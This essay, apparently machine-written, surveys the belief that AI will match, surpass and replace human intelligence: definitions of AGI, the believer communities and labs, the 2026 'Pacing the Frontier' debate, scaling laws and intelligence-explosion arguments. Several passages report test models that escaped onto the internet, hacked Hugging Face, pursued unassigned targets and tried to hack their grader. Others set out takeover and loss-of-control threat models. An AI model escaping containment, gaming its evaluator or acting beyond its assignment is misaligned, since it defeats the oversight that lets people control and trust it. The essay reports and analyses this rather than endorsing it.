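# The belief that AI will equal the human brain and succeed it: claims, believers and critics

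## What is being claimed

Many people who build artificial intelligence, and many who only write about it, believe that present research will produce a machine equal to the human brain. Many of them expect the machine to then far surpass the brain. Some expect it to replace humanity as the dominant intelligence on Earth, and a few would welcome that. An AI system that can do the range of intellectual work a human can is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. There is no agreed test for AGI, which is one reason well-informed people disagree about whether it is decades away, two years away or already here.

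On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that can operate a computer's programs by itself. "For me personally, I do think we're there," its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters. He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man defined AGI or gave a test or threshold for it.

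Brockman's remark can be read in several ways, most of which he supplied himself. He guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model, which is a prediction about how historians will use the word. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment (Fortune, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. Read literally, "we're there" means that a machine can now do what people can do. Many people also take it to mean that the machine works as a brain does, will leave its makers far behind and ought to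 replace them, but the literal claim includes none of this.

### Four claims

Equality is the claim that a machine will match the human brain. Superintelligence is the claim that machines will go far beyond it. Succession is the prediction that AI will take humanity's place. Successionists add that this would be good, or at least acceptable. A person can accept the earlier claims without the later ones, and many do, though people often treat the four as one claim.

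Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed, because chatbots could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Those systems were not superintelligent, and the argument did not require them to be. Going from equality to superintelligence requires a further premise, which Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, gave Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*: "The human level is an arbitrary point." He may be right, but someone who thinks that a system trained on human writing will level off near the best human writing can accept equality and reject the claim about superintelligence.

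OpenAI's leaders accept superintelligence and reject succession. Sam Altman, the chief executive, prefers to talk of a continuous ramp of superintelligence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called human judgement, oversight and control things "to maintain forever". OpenAI has also written that a key long-term role for people will be to decide what is worth doing. These are statements of intent, and the company's wish to keep control of a system much cleverer than the people overseeing it is weak evidence that it, or anyone else, can.

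A person can also expect succession and dread it. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including AI researchers and Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Anyone who thinks that AI will displace humanity if the work continues, and that this would be a disaster, has good reason to sign. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found the branch of AI called reinforcement learning, also predicts succession, but he argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for it rather than fear it.

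Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the next. A high score on a test of office work is relevant to whether AI equals the human brain, but it is poor evidence about who will be in charge in fifty years and no evidence about whether it would be good for AI to succeed humans.

### Three ways to equal a brain

AI could equal the human brain in three senses. It might match the brain's computing power, measured in operations per second. Its internal workings might resemble the activity of neurons. Or it might do the same things equally well, by whatever means.

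None of these implies the others. A data centre with more computing power than a brain could use all of it to stream films. A newborn baby has a working human brain but can do almost no work that an employer would pay for. A machine might do an accountant's whole job by a process unlike any in the accountant's brain.

Most of the current argument is about language models such as Astra, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text. A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units joined by a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During pre-training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. The program then shifts all the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this step over an enormous amount of writing, much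 of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the program strengthens whatever led to a high score. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to do what people intend), according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Developers also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a file for keeping notes.

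Agüera y Arcas argues that learning to predict words can lead to general ability because the task demands far more than grammar. To predict what follows "17 times 24 is", a network needs arithmetic, and to complete other sentences it needs chemistry or some grasp of office politics. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader ability. Brockman had come to a similar view by April 2026, when he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI", as Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

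If that is right, it is right only about performance. In people, language is a distinct faculty, since brain damage can take away someone's words but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, complains that they need the entire internet to learn what they know, whereas a truly intelligent system would need to read less than a human does. These differences do not seem to bother Brockman. In the Stratechery interview he counted whether a model stores memories in its weights or in a written scratchpad among the "details", and asked only whether the system behaves as one would expect a real AI to. So by "there" he means equal performance, and facts about neurons would neither support nor refute that claim.

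### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), from its 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard observed in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, such a system must be good at many kinds of work and do it without a person directing every step. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age, an Australian trade magazine, that "economically valuable" contains an unstated value judgement. What counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so a change in the labour market could move the threshold even if no machine changed. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans",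 which doesn't depend on the labour market but leaves "smarter" unexplained.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says AGI must be able to do any cognitive task that a human can. His company's published wording requires only "most cognitive tasks", according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would disprove a claim to AGI under "any" but hardly weaken it under "most". Hassabis's stricter standard may partly explain why, in October 2026, he still put AGI two to three years away. He had earlier named continuous learning, memory and more reliable reasoning as missing pieces, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by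 2028*.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence". He says human intelligence is specialised, so "general" is the wrong word for a machine that matches it. He prefers "human-level AI".

Researchers outside this contest tend to define intelligence by learning. François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of puzzle tests, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a developer with enough data can get a high score on a known task. By his definition, a machine could do most paid work and still fall short of AGI if it needed vast preparation for each job. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, without mentioning humans.

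Some definitions of AGI have had financial consequences, so it would be naive to read positions based on them as findings about machines. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, was to have no claim on anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI, so it stood to gain if AGI came late. Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

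### How the meaning moved

An early definition comes from a 1997 text on international security, quoted by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It covered systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Complexity and speed describe the brain as hardware, while the other criteria concern performance. The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter is based on work and doesn't mention the brain.

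In the 1990s, the people who talked about building machines with general intelligence were a small group of outsiders. Funding and interest in AI were low, and Goertzel recalls that colleagues took anyone who spoke of real thinking machines for "a nutcase". The group used "general" to mean able to do many kinds of tasks, unlike programs that did one thing. Early language models were general in this sense, though barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. The meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has since shifted in two directions. Companies and researchers lowered the bar by dropping physical tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that once robots kept failing at jobs like folding laundry, common definitions shrank to cognitive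 tasks and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Popular usage, meanwhile, raised the bar. Agüera y Arcas finds that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

OpenAI itself has begun to use the term AGI less. The principles Altman published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Days before the Astra launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

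### Which human?

Every definition that mentions humans must specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan list the candidates: the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. A machine that writes better legal briefs than the average adult has done very little, since the average adult has never written one. If general intelligence requires beating the best specialist in every field, no human has it.

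The choice of tasks matters as much. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines generality as an average:

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here Π is the score of a system A on a task τ, the system works within a budget B of time, memory and tools, and the average runs over a chosen distribution of tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine scores 0.95 on desk work and 0.40 on practical work, and that a person scores 0.80 on both. If desk work makes up nine tenths of the tasks, the machine averages 0.895 and beats the person. If the two kinds count equally, it averages 0.675 and loses. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI with no stated set of tasks is undefined, and so cannot even be false. That seems right for any machine with uneven abilities, and all machines so far have them. The choice of tasks would stop mattering if a machine beat everyone at everything, because it would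 then have the higher average under any weighting.

Some researchers have tried to specify which human AI should be compared with. A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind replaces the single threshold with five levels. The lowest, "Emerging", is roughly the level of an unskilled person, and the higher levels are defined by percentiles of skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI*, by a large group of researchers, uses a well-educated adult. Both choices are reasonable, but a company can still choose a different human for comparison.

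Superintelligence is easier to define than human-level AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for a mind whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all" fields of interest. "Greatly" and "virtually" are loose, but a machine that far outdid the best people in nearly every field would qualify no matter which human it was compared with.

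### The main positions

| Position | Who holds it |
| --- | --- |
| AGI has arrived, or is arriving now | Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang |
| AGI arrived by 2023, because breadth is what counts | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Peter Norvig |
| AGI is a few years off, and important pieces are missing | Demis Hassabis |
| Today's models are not yet general, but machines will surpass people | Ben Goertzel |
| "AGI" has no definition stable enough to settle the matter | Rebecca Johnson, Angshul Majumdar |
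| Superintelligence is coming, and people should stay in control of it | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman |
| Nobody should build superintelligence for now | Signatories of the October 2025 statement |
| AI will succeed humanity, and people should prepare for it without fear | Richard Sutton |

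## The communities that hold the belief

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made two of these claims when computers could do little besides arithmetic. In 1950 he proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would do well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. This was a fairly modest claim about equal performance. In a lecture the following year he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, though he didn't say when.

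The field of artificial intelligence took its name from a grant application that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sent to the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1955. They asked for $13,500 so that ten people could study the subject at Dartmouth College for two months, and the foundation gave them a little over half. They assumed that a machine could be made to simulate any feature of intelligence that someone could describe precisely enough, and they hoped to make a significant advance in a single summer. They also planned to study self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably attempt.

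In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that self-improving machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Most AI researchers spent the next decades on narrower problems, and most of the people who took up Good's idea were outside the field.

### Extropians and singularitarians

In 1988 the philosopher Max More and Tom Bell, later a law professor, started the magazine *Extropy* in California. The title was their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Extropians wanted much longer lives, enhanced minds, settlements in space and very little government. Their email list, which began in 1991, attracted the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a teenager from Chicago named Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thinking machines were only one of its topics, along with freezing the dead for later revival and copying minds into computers.

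Extropianism was one form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism a more academic subject. The association is now called Humanity+.

Singularitarians concentrated on AI. An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity, and others soon used it for people who worked to bring the singularity about. Yudkowsky set out their principles in 2000, when he was twenty. He described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that people could bring about and that would benefit the world. That year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the event, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Within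 eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind. He changed the institute's focus from how to build such a machine to how to make it safe, but he still believed it was coming.

The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, never had many staff. It gained influence through Yudkowsky's writing and its annual Singularity Summit, which began in 2006 with support from the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's charts of computing progress had made the singularity famous. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on how to reason well, first on a blog he shared with Hanson and from 2009 on his own forum, LessWrong. The readers who gathered there call themselves rationalists. Many came for the advice on thinking and then took up the concern about AI. Bostrom presented much of the same argument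 to a wider public in *Superintelligence*.

### How the belief acquired companies

Ben Goertzel, whose colleagues in the 1990s had thought talk of human-level AI was crazy, organized meetings for people trying to build it. He ran a workshop on artificial general intelligence near Washington in 2006 and a conference in Memphis in 2008. The 2013 conference in the series was in Beijing. Shane Legg, who had worked at Goertzel's start-up, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him.

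In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors would have backed a company whose purpose was to build AGI, so Hassabis and Legg went to that year's Singularity Summit, where both were speaking, to approach Thiel. His fund became their first major backer. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

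Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory for building AGI safely. Musk did not want Google to control the technology. Donors pledged $1 billion but paid only a fraction of it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Yudkowsky had spent most of those years warning that such companies might kill everyone, but Altman later credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

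Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million. Dario Amodei had trained as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he began working in AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research, but soon saw serious risks too. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the industry safer, because rivals would copy its methods to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

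By 2025 a company could hold this aim without seeming eccentric. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues collected statements of purpose in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence. Sutskever had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which promised a single product, and Meta was setting up a superintelligence laboratory. In July 2026 *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, from the American television station 6abc, linked to a story in which Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived.

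### Speed and fear

Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2000 divided him from many of his old allies, and believers are still divided along the same line. Both sides think that machines will outdo humans, probably soon, and that the final stage will be very fast because AI will do the AI research, but they disagree about what will happen to the people in charge.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, two of which rest on this shared forecast. Under the dominance doctrine, AI systems eventually take over most of the work of improving AI. A developer's progress then depends on how good its existing systems are, so even a slight lead grows every month. The leader uses its systems to design weapons and defences that nobody else can match, and can then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Believers therefore have a strong reason to hurry, and a stronger one if the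 rival is a dictatorship. Under the extinction doctrine, the same acceleration occurs, but the developer loses control of its AI and gains nothing by winning the race. Under the third doctrine, replacement, AI takes over a great deal of work without upending the economy or the balance of power.

Two of the four authors, Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti, have campaigned against building superintelligence, and the supposed adherents of "dominance" would not choose that word. Many people who want AI developed quickly have no interest in disarming anyone. Some want cures for diseases, and the effective accelerationists, an online movement, treat growth as a good in itself. Still, the paper identifies the question that matters most, which is whether the makers of a superintelligence could reliably control it. If they could, much of the case for stopping would collapse, though worries about who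 the makers are would remain; otherwise, being first would be worthless. Nobody can run the decisive experiment in advance, because it requires a superintelligence.

The people who fear the result disagree about how likely it is and what to do. Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence with anything like present methods is overwhelmingly likely to cause human extinction, and he wants an international ban. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He had expected machines to take decades to overtake people, but had come to think they might take far less time. He considers disaster much less likely than Yudkowsky does. Bostrom did as much as anyone to make the fear respectable, but he also thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

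Amodei has argued on both sides. Amadori and colleagues quote an old pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic was making an argument for dominance, although its founders had left OpenAI largely over safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei writes of "powerful AI" instead of AGI, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do at a computer. According to Semafor, he thought it might be two years away. He also complained that "doomerism" had used language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, though SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

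### Status and friendship in San Francisco

Many of the people who feared AGI and many of those building it had the same friends and donors. When the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of MIRI.

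The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent much of her time among their successors, attending parties and conferences and interviewing researchers off the record. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she had asked them what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades to do. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea, and most expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years. They kept building it, some because they were optimistic about the results and some because they thought the technology would come whatever they did. Others hoped to secure their own position before everyone without a stake in AI sank into a "permanent underclass".

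Sun found that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. The word suggested a passive pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Founders could gain standing by sounding reckless, as the start-up Mechanize did by advertising its aim of automating all human labour. Sun thinks this matters because so few people can build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, that the field's direction depends on what talented people in their twenties choose to work on. Fewer of them will choose safety if caution looks embarrassing. She believes technical safety research has suffered less from this than policy work, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have said the problem is real.

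She also met influential people who did not much care whether humans stayed in charge. One worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running things after AGI. She doesn't think this view is common inside the companies. Her sources are anonymous and she did not choose them at random, so her account is good evidence that such attitudes exist, but not of how many people hold them.

Status can work in the other direction too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that rivals take more interest in a practice after hearing this a few times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written about AI risk for years, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. That would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about, he writes in *On Dario’s Second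 Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Seven weeks after Sun's interview, caution looked less socially risky. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. They therefore wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down together, but they did not yet call for a slowdown.

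Fortune reported that the signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had escaped onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models.

The signers were a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, passes on an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. He adds that a far higher share of the best-known researchers signed, and that Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. Most of those who did not sign may have disagreed, been nervous or not been asked. *Pacing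 the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, with 267 names withheld. One OpenAI employee, well known online as "roon", signed with his real name, but the organisers listed him as roon because they thought it would be cooler.

The careful wording made it easy to sign, since even someone who thought the danger slight but worth preparing for could accept every sentence. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the wording. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way. He found it absurdly mild to open by saying that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Mowshowitz thinks a blunter text would have lost many of the signatures. Both are probably right,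 so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees share Soares's fears.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September his former chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet.

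He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. Studying AI's dangers on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes current models are good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two to study them would be worthwhile.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Then companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei shared Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point. It added that letting others watch is different from slowing down, and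 that everything that would actually slow Anthropic depended on somebody else.

Other chief executives replied within a day or so, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected their answers. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but did not want a few companies to have control. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, thought the plan was meant to give them that control, and called it a cartel. David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies that if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it, without demanding new regulations first.

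Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had set out the companies' answer to Sacks in July. All of them might prefer a slower race, but whichever one slows down first falls behind. An agreement between competitors might also break American antitrust law, which is why Amodei wanted an exemption. Still, Sacks had a point, because OpenAI and Anthropic each later made short delays on their own, without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build others, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says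 He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's worry was genuine. But he objected that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that an industry in that position should not police itself. Jensen Huang had said earlier that AI companies were frightening customers to sell them security products. Commercial motives are a good reason to want outside auditors, but they don't show that the danger is unreal. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to delay its next model.

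In the second essay, Amodei still rejects a full pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He says he believes AI can be built safely and would stop if he changed his mind. Mowshowitz found no argument for that belief in the essay, nor any account of how Anthropic would discover that the belief was wrong. He also reports that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised.

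Altman was just as divided. On 30 November he called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and OpenAI said it would rather never build a superintelligence than surrender human control. The next day, at an Amazon conference, he said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*. In October he had described to his staff three ways the industry might develop AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Yudkowsky had used nearly the same example on the rationalist forums in 2022 to illustrate how drastic a step might be needed to stop an AI race.

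### Believers in China

Chinese companies have adopted the same goal. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund and told Chinese interviewers that its goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said in February 2025 that AGI was now the company's main goal. The same week, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years. Zhu Songchun left a professorship in Los Angeles to run a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing. He also wants AGI, but thinks training ever larger language models is the wrong way to get it.

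Some Chinese scientists share the fear. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese scientists met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement of limits that no AI should cross. One limit was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei had a similar worry two years later.

Sun spent some weeks interviewing people in China and came away doubting the common view that the Chinese are simply more optimistic about technology. She told Qureshi that their attitude was closer to pragmatism, because they assume AI is coming and intend to make the best of it. Some of her San Francisco researchers reasoned in much the same way.

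Amodei's third step depends on the Chinese government, but China's state-run *Global Times* called his essay an attempt to hold back the country's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's supply of advanced chips while negotiating with it. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

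## The case that current research leads beyond human intelligence

Yudkowsky wants to ban superintelligence and Altman wants to build it, but they expect it for much the same reasons. Believers differ over details, but most would accept an argument like this one:

1. Physical brains produce human minds, so a physical system can be intelligent.
2. Artificial learning systems improve predictably as developers give them more computing power and data.
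3. The improvement will continue at least until AI can do AI research.
4. AI will then take over most of that research.
5. Each improvement will speed up the next, so AI will soon pass the human level and go far beyond it.

Scientists have observed that minds depend on brains and that learning systems improve with scale. Believers also assume that a computer can do whatever a brain does, which some critics reject. Believers then forecast that AI will one day do most AI research, and the help it already gives researchers is some evidence for this. They also forecast that a machine will improve itself far past the human level, but nobody has seen this happen, so that forecast rests on theory.

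### Scaling and its limits

The most predictable thing about a language model is its error in guessing the next token, which researchers call the loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that no network could remove, because people do not write entirely predictably. The other letters are constants. The team estimated β at about 0.28, which means that ten times as much text removes roughly half of the error that comes from having too little text. Another tenfold increase removes roughly half of what is left, so progress is dependable, but each step takes far more text than the last.

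A low loss doesn't show what jobs a model can do, so researchers often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Its figures imply that each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points. Better algorithms have a similar effect because they let developers train an equally good model with less compute. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

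The obvious objection is that companies will run out of chips, electricity or money. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and even fourfold annual growth multiplies it about a thousand times in five years. Even as chips improve, companies must buy many more of them and find the power to run them. Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, which Cunningham and colleagues note has historically depended on more computing. Good training data could also run short, although some researchers argue that better algorithms mostly help a network learn more from the same data.

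Believers can reply that sales of AI pay for more chips, and that the growth only has to last until AI can do the research. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, saw no shortage of chips or data that would stop the company's progress within 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A year without a shortage may be enough for someone who thinks automated research is nearly here, but anyone who thinks it is twenty years away has to assume far more growth.

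### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil had a more general reason to expect the trend to continue. He argued that evolution and technology both speed up because each uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, he pointed out in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), they were designing new computers with the help of existing ones, which worked out many of the details. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, and that machines would surpass human intelligence within a few decades.

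The feedback Kurzweil describes is real, but it doesn't guarantee acceleration, because good ideas can become harder to find faster than the tools for finding them improve. Economists who studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors found that steady progress required more and more research. Chips, one of Kurzweil's best examples, improved at a steady rate only because the industry kept putting more effort into them. His law describes a historical pattern that could end.

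### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 relies much less on history. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

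It follows from Good's definition that the machine could design a better one. It does not follow how much better the new machine would be, or how long the work would take. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. A simple equation shows why that return matters so much:

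dA/dt = A^r

A is the ability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and r sets how strongly ability affects that speed. If ability doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^r. That is about 1.4 when r is 0.5, exactly 2 when r is 1, and about 2.8 when r is 1.5. Starting from A = 1, the solution is e^t when r is 1, and otherwise

A = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r))

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
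| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | unlimited |

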